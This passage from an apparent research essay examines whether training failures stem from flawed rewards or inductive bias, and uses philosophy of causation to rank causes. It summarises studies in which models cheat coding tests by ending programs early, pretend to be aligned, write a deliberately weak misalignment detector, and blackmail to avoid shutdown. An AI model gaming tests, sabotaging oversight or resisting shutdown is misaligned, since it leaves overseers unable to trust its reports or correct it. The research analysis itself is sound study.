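In reinforcement learning, the definition involves the reward function R, the training distribution d and the learning procedure A. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns in situations drawn from d. The policies that fit the feedback are those that come within a small margin ε of the best possible score:

F = {π : J(π) ≥ J_max − ε}

Training involves chance, so running A twice can produce two different policies. Let P_A(π | R, d) be the probability that it produces π. The inductive bias of A is the way these probabilities differ among the policies in F. For two policies that both fit, the strength of the bias is the ratio

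P_A(π₁ | R, d) / P_A(π₂ | R, d)

A ratio of 1 means no preference. For CoinRun, π₁ could stand for all policies that run right and π₂ for those that go to the coin. The margin ε allows for near-ties, as with the policy that kept collecting shields.

The number of bad policies in F does not determine the bias, because a million bad policies could have a smaller total probability under P_A than a single good one. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo expects highly capable policies to have strong inductive biases towards misaligned goals, partly because policies with many different misaligned goals could earn as much reward as good ones by acting deceptively. That argument is a reason to think that F contains many bad policies, but how often training produces one depends on P_A.

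One way to estimate the probabilities is to look at the network before training. *Solomonoff induction* describes work by Mingard and colleagues on small networks that compute true-or-false functions. They defined a function's prior probability as the chance that randomly drawn parameters compute it, and used this to look for a bias towards simple functions. Such a bias would help explain why networks do well on new data, if the data also have a simple structure. It might also favour "go right" over "go to the coin", since running right doesn't require finding the coin.

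Inductive bias differs from regularization, in which designers deliberately penalize complicated solutions and accept a slightly worse fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this distinction and calls the bias of deep learning implicit because nobody explicitly designed the algorithm to have it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), however, uses "implicit regularization" for a preference that comes from the training algorithm, initialization, parameterization and training path.

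### How training breaks a tie

A model with two adjustable numbers is enough to show most of these influences. Suppose an agent's pull to the right is c·x + e·y, where x is 1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and y is defined the same way for the end of the level. A negative pull sends the agent left. In training, the coin and the end are always on the right, so x = y = 1. Training adjusts c and e until the pull equals 2, so every pair with c + e = 2 fits perfectly.

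In a new level, the coin is on the left and the end is on the right, so the net pull to the right is e − c, where e is the pull toward the end and c is the pull toward the coin. Gradient descent, the standard optimizer, changes each adjustable number in proportion to its effect on the error. The values it reaches depend on details unrelated to the coin.

| Learning procedure | Final c and e | Pull in the new level |
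|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from c = 0, e = 0 | 1 and 1 | 0, no preference |
| Gradient descent from c = 1, e = −1 | 2 and 0 | −2, towards the coin |
| Gradient descent from zero, with e computed as 3v and v adjustable | 0.2 and 1.8 | 1.6, towards the end |
| The same, with an optimizer that moves c and v by equal steps | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1, towards the end |

The second row changes the starting values, the third the architecture and the fourth the optimizer. All four procedures get the same feedback and end with zero error. In the first row, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest c² + e². *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that gradient-based training of linear models is known to select such minimum-norm solutions, but that understanding of nonlinear networks is still incomplete. Large language models are nonlinear networks, and nobody can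 fill in a table like this for one.

Exploration matters too, because a policy only gets scores for what it tries. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained open models on coding problems whose tests the models could cheat. Some models knew about the cheats only from documents they had read in an earlier stage. To get these models to cheat, the researchers had to allow more attempts per problem and loosen the limit on how much one update could raise an action's probability. Even then, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. All four learned when the prompt also described the cheats.

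Failures of exploration don't fit Mitchell's definition of inductive bias well. The GPT-OSS models weren't choosing between policies that earned equal reward, because cheating earned more than failing honestly. They never found the cheating policy. People commonly use "inductive bias" both for a preference between equally rewarded policies and for a failure to find a higher-scoring one, although more attempts would help only with the latter.

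The order of training is another influence, because each stage starts from the parameters that the previous stage produced.

### The coin that never moved

The fixed position of the coin in CoinRun is part of the training distribution d, not an error in the reward function or an inductive bias of the agent's network or optimizer. If the designers had moved the coin around during training, R and A would have stayed the same, but "go right" would no longer have been in F.

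Ngo's distinction between incorrect rewards and inductive biases obscures this factor. The rewards an agent receives depend on both R and d, so the fixed coin could count as a problem with the rewards, though no individual reward was wrong. It could also count as bad generalization, though almost any learner might have done the same. Højmark and colleagues describe the case more neutrally as right outputs for the wrong reasons.

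In language models, the relevant feature of the training distribution can be much less obvious than a coin. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes experiments in which a little training on bad answers made models misbehave broadly, and a handful of good answers seemed to correct this almost at once. The apparent correction depended largely on response length. When the researchers equalised the lengths but kept the content, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour. Nothing in the labels or the model would have led anyone to suspect answer length.

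### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of the fixed coin. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, and had another model write wrong answers that reflect common mistakes. They then made two training sets from the same 1,266 questions and options, with every label correct in both. They shuffled the options in one set and always put the correct answer at A in the other.

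The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and makes the better-scoring answers more probable. Models earned reward for choosing the correct option and for using the required format, but not for good reasoning or for choosing the option that their reasoning supported. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

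Many models learned to pick A. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 percent to 31 percent, while its rate of choosing A rose from 26 percent to 94 percent. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 percent after training on shuffled options. After training on the always-A set, it chose A 99 percent of the time and scored about 26 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. But some larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely used the shortcut, although they had trained on the same questions with the same scoring rule.

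Some of the models that picked option A could still do the maths. In one problem, juice box B costs 5 dollars more than box A, box C costs 7 dollars more than box A, and the question is how much more C costs than B. A Qwen2.5-3B model correctly worked out 2 dollars, which was option D, and then answered with option A. Mishra and colleagues call this reasoning-answer decoupling. They used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to count how often a model's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model selected a wrong one. They then trained the always-A models for another 200 steps on shuffled options and counted again.

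| Model | Decoupling after shuffled training | After always-A training | After further shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.4% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

The rates depend heavily on the method of measurement. A stricter check, which compares only the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave 19 percent instead of 66 percent for the always-A version of Qwen2.5-3B. It still showed far more decoupling after always-A training than after shuffled training in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B. A low rate is also ambiguous, since the model may have not used the shortcut or may have been unable to solve the problem.

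Recovery was uneven, and a model could look repaired on the maths test when it wasn't. After the extra training, two runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84 percent of the time on 50 questions about other school and college subjects. Two runs of Llama 3.2-3B chose it 76 and 72 percent of the time. The order of training evidently mattered, because models trained only on shuffled options chose A much less often.

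The researchers also asked for career advice, with "earning money by killing people" as option A and honest work as option B. The always-A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84 percent of 50 samples, and in 70 percent after the extra training. When the researchers swapped the options, it never chose killing. The model had learned to prefer a position, but someone who saw only the first version of the question might have concluded that it had learned to approve of killing.

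The reward rule and the training questions were the same for every model, but only some models failed, so neither the reward nor the training distribution can explain the difference between them. (The scores did differ, because they depended on each model's answers.) GRPO might explain part of it. The algorithm learns from differences between answers to the same question, so a model that already gets every answer right hardly changes. The first stage of training also asked for a letter without any reasoning, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn than the maths. Mishra and colleagues did not test either idea. They report that size alone doesn't predict which models fail, and that the preference for A generally emerged during training.

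### From insecure code to bad advice

Inductive bias also affects how far a habit spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. Fine-tuning means further training on a small set of examples, which the model learns to imitate. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Among the examples in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, one model suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, offered money-making tips that all involved theft or violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure.

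The training examples were clearly wrong, because they showed an assistant doing something its users would not want. They explain why the models wrote insecure code but not the expired medicines, since a model that wrote insecure code and was otherwise pleasant would have fitted them equally well. In a follow-up that Astral Codex Ten also describes, models learned to give the nineteenth-century names of birds, which were harmless, and began to express nineteenth-century views, such as that a woman's place is in the home.

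Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads like this, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which also cites evidence that measured misalignment shifts substantially when different judges score the same outputs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examined several possible influences. Changing the learning schedule did not produce versions that fitted the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere. But the network's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its scores afterwards, which suggests that the starting parameters matter a good deal.

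The size of the effect varies too. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Olmo-32B on insecure code, its overall misalignment score rose by only about 4 percentage points.

### Permission to cheat

Training on insecure code is rather artificial, whereas reward hacking happens by accident in ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reward hacking spreads in the same way. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in the prompt or through invented documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic actually used and where these cheats were possible. One cheat is to end the program before the tests run, so that no test fails.

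The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward in training. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with the code for the safety study itself, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human ratings made the model behave well in chats but not in programming tasks.

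OpenAI found a milder version of this earlier in the year. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares a reward-hacking version of o3-mini with one that did not hack. Deception about tool use increased during training in the version that hacked and decreased in the other.

Anthropic's researchers then changed only the prompt that accompanied the training tasks. Prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings against cheating made that misbehaviour much worse. The model kept cheating in training either way. Allowing the cheating in the prompt is called inoculation prompting, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses it in training Claude.

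In *Shallow Beliefs*, Arun Jose and Julian Stastny repeated the main comparison on a smaller scale, training the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. In ordinary runs, the models that learned to hack reached a hack rate of nearly 100 percent and misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36. The score averages ten measures, including how often the model framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In other runs, the researchers added a statement to the prompt that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". Those models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that never learned to hack.

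The prompt is part of the model's situation, so this experiment changed the training distribution while the reward function and the learning algorithm stayed the same. It arguably also changed whether the feedback was correct. Rewarding a cheat is a mistake if the instructions forbid it, but much less clearly one if they allow it, so the same score for the same code can be incorrect after one prompt and acceptable after another. Similarly, in the experiment with honest answers, deleting an instruction changed what models learned. Treating the training distribution as a third factor is useful, but the three factors aren't independent.

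Alternatively, the model may have learned to misbehave only when the prompt contains the permission, so that tests without it look clean. The two Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* behaved like this, since they almost stopped cheating once the extra sentence was removed. But if any distinctive prompt could limit misbehaviour to the prompts that contain it, a warning should have worked as well as permission. At Anthropic, warnings made things worse, which suggests that the meaning of the prompt matters, at least for Anthropic's model.

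### Everything except the reward

Other groups have had trouble reproducing these results. Golechha and colleagues trained four open models and found that they cheated consistently but did not consistently misbehave in other ways. Their most misaligned prompted runs had overall misalignment scores between 4 and 6.4 percent. One small model learned to cheat under all six versions of its prompt, and on two tests misalignment was highest under the prompts meant to prevent it. The random seed also had a large effect. After training on documents about cheating, two runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in their seed framed a colleague in 65 and 39 percent of tests.

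In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no spread from cheating to wider misbehaviour. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of coding environments without first giving them documents about cheating. Both models came to cheat often, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. They scored around zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training. A prompt calling reward hacking profoundly unsafe reduced the cheating for a while and did not cause wider misbehaviour.

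Ngo observes that people often lump the factors affecting generalization together as "inductive bias". If the term covers everything except the reward, then the claim that Anthropic's model had a different inductive bias means little more than that the models learned different things from similar rewards, which is what needed explaining. Similarly, saying that Qwen2.5-1.5B failed in the option-A experiment because of its inductive bias doesn't help anyone predict which model will fail next.

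Yudelson and Ivanov do better because their hypotheses name particular components. One is that Kimi and GPT-OSS can't become broadly misaligned. They tested this by fine-tuning both models on bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done, and both became misaligned. Another is that a wide variety of cheats teaches the model a set of tricks, whereas a few simple cheats teach it to see itself as a cheater. A third is that the documents about cheating matter because they teach reward hacking as a single concept that the model can connect with malice. Anthropic saw misalignment without such documents, so they can't be necessary, though its prompts may have had a similar effect.

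Golechha and colleagues varied the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its starting behaviour. With a higher penalty, models cheated while writing reasoning that looked like an attempt to solve the problem, and they showed less misalignment. The comparison rests on very few runs, so it may not hold up. But it is the right kind of evidence for a claim about inductive bias, because a sceptic can test the claim by changing the penalty.

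Selective publication may also make the bias look stronger than it is. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post said that several private attempts to produce broad misalignment by teaching reward hacking had failed, and that most people never heard of them for that reason. Anthropic's later results are also more mixed. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. The model did very harmful things when there was a clear grader to satisfy, but appeared aligned in tests without one.

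### Where the clock starts

Many of these explanations concern a model's starting parameters, which are part of its inductive bias during reinforcement learning. A game-playing agent usually starts with random parameters, while a language model starts with parameters from earlier training, first on a huge amount of text and then often on examples of good answers. The language model therefore learned this part of its inductive bias from an earlier training signal.

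*Shallow Beliefs* shows how an earlier training stage can change what a model learns from the same rewards. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither training on these documents nor learning to reward-hack had much effect by itself on a model's ethical answers. A model that trained on the documents and then learned to reward-hack judged actions by their consequences significantly more often. The researchers had used the documents to cause this deliberately, but someone who looked only at the reinforcement-learning stage would call it an odd inductive bias.

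Removing an association is harder than adding one. Models that read documents presenting hacking as compatible with good behaviour before they learned to hack had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than every run without documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining had already linked hacking with malice and that their documents strengthened the link. If so, the text a model reads early in training could determine how it reacts to a faulty test much later. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post guessed that newer models might generalise less from hacking to other misbehaviour because the internet now contains many examples of coding assistants that cheat without being evil.

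Anthropic similarly changed its view of why Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being shut down in up to 96 percent of scenarios in one test. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that the company first suspected the later stages of training. It now believes that the behaviour came from internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to survive, and that later training at the time made it neither better nor worse.

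If we count only the later stages as training, the tendency to blackmail was already in the starting parameters, and the failure looks inner. If we include pretraining, the training signal taught the model to predict stories about evil machines. Those predictions were correct, so it still isn't obvious that the feedback was wrong, though one might say that the developers chose the wrong text. The choice of starting point also depends on who is investigating the failure. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's open model has to take the starting parameters as given, while the company that made the model can go back and change the pretraining text.

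## What "primarily caused" can mean

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo sorts failures by whether incorrect rewards or inductive biases primarily caused them, but he does not define "primarily". Lawyers, philosophers and geneticists have had similar trouble ranking the causes of fires, deaths and human height, and several of their answers also apply to machine learning.

### The but-for test

Under the simplest test, a factor is a cause if the failure would not have happened without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made this idea central to his account of what people ordinarily mean by causation. As *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* explains, x is necessary in the circumstances for y if x and y are distinct events, both occurred, and y would not have occurred without x.

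The boat in CoastRunners would not have circled the lagoon if the targets there had been worth nothing, or if the learning algorithm had been too weak to discover the trick. Both the points and the algorithm were therefore causes. The test gives the same result whenever a failure needs both factors, and it offers no way to rank them.

Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire to separate two situations. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't, let MD be 1 if an arsonist drops a match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. In very wet wood, a fire takes both:

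FF = min(L, MD)

In dry wood, either is enough:

FF = max(L, MD)

If a forest is so wet that it takes both lightning and a match to start a fire, each passes the but-for test. If the forest is dry enough for either to start the fire alone, and both occur, neither passes, because removing just one would not have prevented the fire.

A training failure can have two causes, each sufficient on its own. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users both because raters reward flattery and because its starting parameters favour it. Correcting only the ratings or replacing only the starting parameters would then leave the flattery in place, so an investigator who tries one repair at a time will wrongly conclude that neither factor matters.

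Halpern stresses that a causal judgment is always relative to a model of the situation, and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because it turns a disagreement about the word "cause" into one about which model describes the world better. Developers can settle such disagreements more easily than fire investigators can, at least when training takes few resources, because they can change one thing and retrain the system.

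### What surrounds a cause

In an earlier paper, *Causes and Conditions* (1965), Mackie considered a house fire that experts blame on an electrical short circuit. The experts know the short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also know it wasn't sufficient, since the house would not have caught fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. According to Mackie, the experts mean when they call it the cause that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough for a fire, and that the other conditions would not have been enough without the short circuit.

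He named this an inus condition, from the initials of "insufficient", "necessary", "unnecessary" and "sufficient". The cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions, and the set is unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In symbols, A is an inus condition of P if P happens exactly when

(A and X) or Y

holds, and neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. X stands for the other conditions that A needs, and Y for all the other ways of getting P. Someone who says that A caused P usually also claims that A and X were present and that the alternatives in Y were not.

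For the boat, A could be the points in the lagoon. X would then include targets that reappear, enough practice, and an algorithm able to find the trick. But A could equally be the algorithm, and X would then include the points. Mackie's account improves on the but-for test by making explicit how much else a cause depends on, but it doesn't select one cause. Mackie acknowledged this and remarked that ordinary talk about causes doesn't require a unique one.

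Mackie also noticed that what we call the cause depends on which cases we compare. He called this range of cases the causal field. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it can't explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Likewise, in the option-A experiment, the fixed position of the answer explains why a model did worse than its copy trained on shuffled questions, but not why it did worse than other models trained on the fixed ones.

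According to Mackie, it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a possible cause or as part of the field, though we can't do both at once. If one company treats a model's starting parameters as a possible cause and another treats them as part of the field, the companies may give different answers about what primarily caused the same failure, even if they agree on everything that happened.

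### Four failure rates

"Primarily" suggests an amount, so one might try to measure how much each factor contributed. Suppose a laboratory trains a system many times with each combination of two rewards and two learners. One reward is correct and the other has a flaw. One learner has a bias toward a certain kind of misbehaviour and the other, the comparison learner, does not. These are the percentages of runs that end in misbehaviour (the numbers here and below are invented):

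| | Comparison learner | Biased learner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward | 2% | 10% |
| Flawed reward | 10% | 90% |

The laboratory released a system with both the flawed reward and the biased learner. Correcting the reward alone would have lowered the failure rate by 80 percentage points, from 90 percent to 10, and so would replacing the learner alone. These reductions add up to 160 points, although the two factors together raised the rate by only 88 points, from 2 percent to 90.

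The sum is too high because it counts many failures twice. Take 100 runs with both factors, of which 90 fail. If adding a factor never prevents a failure, then at least 72 of those 90 runs would have gone well after either repair, so they belong to both savings. The number 72 is also the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both factors are present:

interaction = 90 − 10 − 10 + 2 = 72

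Each factor by itself adds 8 points to the 2 percent that fail anyway. The interaction supplies the other 72 of the 88.

Any division of the 88 points therefore has to decide who gets the 72. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for sharing the winnings of a group of players. It adds the factors one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each one raises the total when it arrives, and takes the average. The flawed reward adds 8 points if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley share is

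(8 + 80) / 2 = 44

The biased learner also gets 44, and the shares add up to 88 as they should. But the rule splits the 72-point interaction equally, and the four rates provide no evidence that 36 of those points belong to the reward.

The shares also depend on how finely we divide the factors. Suppose the learner's bias comes from its architecture and its optimizer together, and neither has any effect without the other. If we count them as two factors, there are three factors in total, which can be added in six orders. The reward adds 80 points in the two orders where it comes last and 8 points in the other four. Describing the learner in this extra detail therefore lowers the reward's share from 44 points to 32, while the architecture and the optimizer get 28 each.

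Some cases are much easier. In the second row below, the flawed reward adds 40 points with either learner, and the biased learner adds 10 with either reward. These effects add up to the 50 points that need explaining, and the Shapley rule gives the same 40 and 10, so it is reasonable to attribute four fifths of the increase to the reward.

| Case | Neither | Flawed reward only | Biased learner only | Both | Saved by correcting the reward | Saved by replacing the learner | Interaction |
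|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting | 2% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Additive | 2% | 42% | 12% | 52% | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Multiplying | 2% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 32 |

The third row shows that whether factors interact can depend on the scale. In percentage points, the interaction is 32. In ratios there is none, because each factor makes failure five times as likely whether or not the other is present, and 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. Someone who thinks in ratios would say the factors work independently and contribute equally.

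Choosing ratios doesn't settle the matter either, since one can count good runs instead of bad ones. The share of good runs is 98 percent with neither factor, 90 percent with either one alone and 50 percent with both. Each factor alone reduces the share of good runs to about 92 percent of what it was. If the factors worked independently on this scale, about 83 percent of runs with both would be good. The log-odds that Højmark and colleagues used to compare coding habits treat good and bad runs alike, but the factors interact on that scale too. Without an interaction in log-odds, 38 percent of runs with both factors would fail, rather than 50 percent.

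The scale should fit the purpose. Percentage points suit a laboratory that wants to know how many failures a repair would prevent. Ratios may suit a researcher who thinks that misbehaviour takes two steps and that each factor makes a different step five times as likely. The first row shows an interaction on all of these scales, because the two factors together cause far more failures than their separate effects would predict.

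### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why such divisions fail in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). He was discussing attempts to measure how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can credit each with the number he laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to split a person's height into a genetic part and an environmental part, each measured in inches.

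The additive case resembles the two bricklayers, and the interacting case resembles the man with the mortar. Lewontin also warned against confusing this problem with one that doctors sometimes face, which is whether a patient's disorder comes from a single rare gene or from the normal mixture of genes and environment. A patient may belong to one group or the other, but genes and environment are not alternatives in that way, since every trait comes from both. Rewards and learners are related as environments and genes are, so "Was it the reward or the inductive bias?" is a different kind of question from the doctors', although it sounds similar.

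Scientists have often tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation between people in a population is associated with differences in their genes. They usually do this with the analysis of variance. Lewontin objected that the result holds only for the population studied, because it depends on how common each gene and each environment is there.

The first table of failure rates shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that in a survey of many laboratories, one in ten uses the flawed reward, nine in ten use the biased learner, and the two choices are unrelated. An analysis of variance would attribute 88 percent of the variation in failure rates to the reward, 4 percent to the learner and 8 percent to their interaction. If instead nine in ten used the flawed reward and one in ten the biased learner, it would attribute 88 percent to the learner and 4 percent to the reward,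 even though the four failure rates have not changed.

Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variation, as Lewontin pointed out. If every laboratory in the first survey switched to the biased learner, their learners would no longer differ, but the variance of their failure rates would rise by about 7 percent. This is because more laboratories would be using the learner for which the choice of reward matters most.

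Lewontin was especially concerned that people would use these shares to judge which interventions could work. Even when genes account for all the variation in a trait within a population, a simple change in the environment may alter the trait completely. Similarly, if every laboratory used the flawed reward, differences in the learners' inductive biases would account for all the variation in failure rates, but correcting the reward would still cut the biased learner's failure rate from 90 percent to 10 percent.

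He proposed studying the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. His example was fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes, raised at three temperatures. Many of the survival curves crossed, so a chromosome that did better than another at one temperature could do worse at a different one. The table of four failure rates is a very small norm of reaction. It is more useful than any pair of shares calculated from it, because it shows developers what each repair would do.

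*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement among biologists and philosophers that it makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit for a single organism's trait, although one of them may account for more of the variation in a population. The paper also argues that the analysis of variance is badly suited even to measuring their contributions to that variation.

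Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors. Observing that two varieties of a plant differ in height doesn't identify the genes responsible. Similarly, a machine-learning laboratory may find that one learner fails more often than another without knowing whether the architecture, the optimizer or the starting parameters made the difference.

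Even the additive case may not be a true division. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) describes a question of this kind that classical physics can answer, whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. One law gives the gravitational force that a mass produces and another gives the electrical force that a charge produces, so we can calculate each force separately and compare their sizes.

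Training has no such laws, so we can't calculate how much misbehaviour a reward produces before any learner has responded to it. The 40 points in the additive case measure the difference between training with the flawed reward and training with the correct one. We can't use them to work out how much of the misbehaviour in a particular run came from the reward and how much from the learner, because neither produces any behaviour alone. So "primarily caused by the reward" can at best mean that changing the reward would have made a bigger difference than changing the learner.

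### Degrees of responsibility

Mackie's account left open cases in which two events happen together and either alone would have produced the result. For example, lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw. Mackie thought our ordinary concept of cause doesn't deal clearly with such cases and that we are free to add a rule for them.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add one that yields a number. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters passes the but-for test, since the result would have changed if any one of them had switched sides. If the candidate wins 11–0, no supporter passes, though between them they clearly elected someone. The definition therefore allows other votes to change first. A factor's degree of responsibility is

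1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on that factor. A factor that isn't a cause gets zero. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five others have to switch first, so each has 1/6.

When a failure needs both a flawed reward and a biased learner, the formula gives each factor a responsibility of 1, meaning that repairing either one would have prevented the failure. When either factor would have been enough, as with the flattering chatbot, each gets 1/2, because repairing it prevents the failure only if the other is repaired too. The two factors score equally in both cases, so a developer can't use the scores to determine which was the primary cause. The scores aren't shares of responsibility either, since they add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second.

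With more than two factors, the scores can differ, but they then depend on how we count the factors. Suppose the reward contains three separate errors, each of which would be enough to mislead the biased learner, while the comparison learner would ignore all three. The learner has a responsibility of 1. Each error has only 1/3, because the other two must be removed before removing it would change the outcome, so the learner seems to be the main cause. But if we treat the three errors as one factor, "the reward was wrong", that factor also has a responsibility of 1.

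Chockler and Halpern found a similar sensitivity in an example about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In a simple model that records only who threw, each child has a responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model that also records whose rock hit, Billy has a responsibility of 0 and Suzy can have a responsibility of 1. Hers goes back to 1/2 if we assume Billy's aim is perfect and so exclude the possibility that he throws and misses.

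The formula also assumes that the factors fully determine the outcome. But training involves chance, and in the first table one run in ten goes well despite both problems. Halpern recommends putting chance influences into a background variable and holding its value fixed. In training, this would mean keeping the random numbers the same and asking how the same run would have turned out with a different reward or learner. A laboratory that knows only the failure rates usually can't answer this for a single run.

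### Compared with which learner?

The calculations so far have assumed a comparison learner, but investigators have to choose one. The reward has a more natural baseline than the learner does. Investigators may disagree about whether feedback has to reward only the right outputs or also the right reasons, but once they agree on a standard, removing the flaw means giving the reward that meets it. For example, the boat's designers could have rewarded it for finishing the race.

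Nobody can remove inductive bias the way they can remove incorrect rewards, since every learner needs some bias. Replacing a learner means choosing another with a different bias, and how much this reduces the failure depends on the replacement.

Suppose a system fails 90 percent of the time and would fail 10 percent of the time with a correct reward. The laboratory tries three other learners with the same flawed reward, and they fail 10, 60 and 95 percent of the time. Replacing the current learner would therefore lower the failure rate by 80 points, lower it by 30 or raise it by 5. Compared with the first alternative, the current learner's bias contributes as much to the failure as the reward does. Compared with the second, it contributes much less, and compared with the third, it slightly reduces the failure rate.

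The claim "The failure was primarily caused by inductive bias" is therefore incomplete unless it names an alternative for comparison, as in "compared with the same network and a higher KL penalty". The corresponding claim about rewards usually doesn't need this addition. The alternative should also be able to do the task. An algorithm too weak to steer the boat would never have circled the lagoon, so allowing that comparison would let us attribute almost any failure of a competent system to inductive bias.

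Once both baselines are fixed, we can sometimes rank the factors even if they interact. Suppose the failure rate is 2 percent with neither factor, 60 percent with the flawed reward alone, 10 percent with the biased learner alone and 90 percent with both. In the system with both problems, correcting the reward lowers the failure rate by 80 percentage points, and replacing the learner lowers it by 30. In the clean system, introducing the flawed reward raises the rate by 58 points, and introducing the biased learner raises it by 8. There is no correct way to divide the 22-point interaction between the two factors, but the reward has the larger effect by 50 points in both comparisons.

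With two factors, the order depends only on whether the flawed reward alone causes more failures than the biased learner alone, here 60 percent against 10. The order is the same wherever we start and whether we use ratios or percentage points. This gives "primary" a definite meaning without requiring shares. Applying it takes four training conditions, or at least the two with a single problem each, and an agreed alternative for each of the reward and the learner. In the earlier interacting case, both single-problem rates were 10 percent, so the factors tie and neither is primary.

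### Naming the abnormal condition

Most people who name the cause of a failure have not run these experiments. They pick one of the many conditions the failure needed, which philosophers call causal selection. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that people tend to pick whatever is abnormal. For example, people don't blame oxygen for a house fire, but they do blame it for a fire in a factory that takes special care to keep oxygen out, even though it plays the same chemical part in both fires.

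The philosopher Germund Hesslow explained causal selection through comparison. We usually compare the case with another where the effect did not occur, and pick a condition that differs between them. This is close to Mackie's causal field. Oxygen is present in houses whether or not they burn, so we don't pick it as the cause of a house fire. In the factory, the obvious comparison is a normal day, when no oxygen is present, so we do pick it.

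Moral rules influence the choice too. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a receptionist keeps her desk stocked with pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one but has none left. People mostly say that the professor caused the problem, though the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

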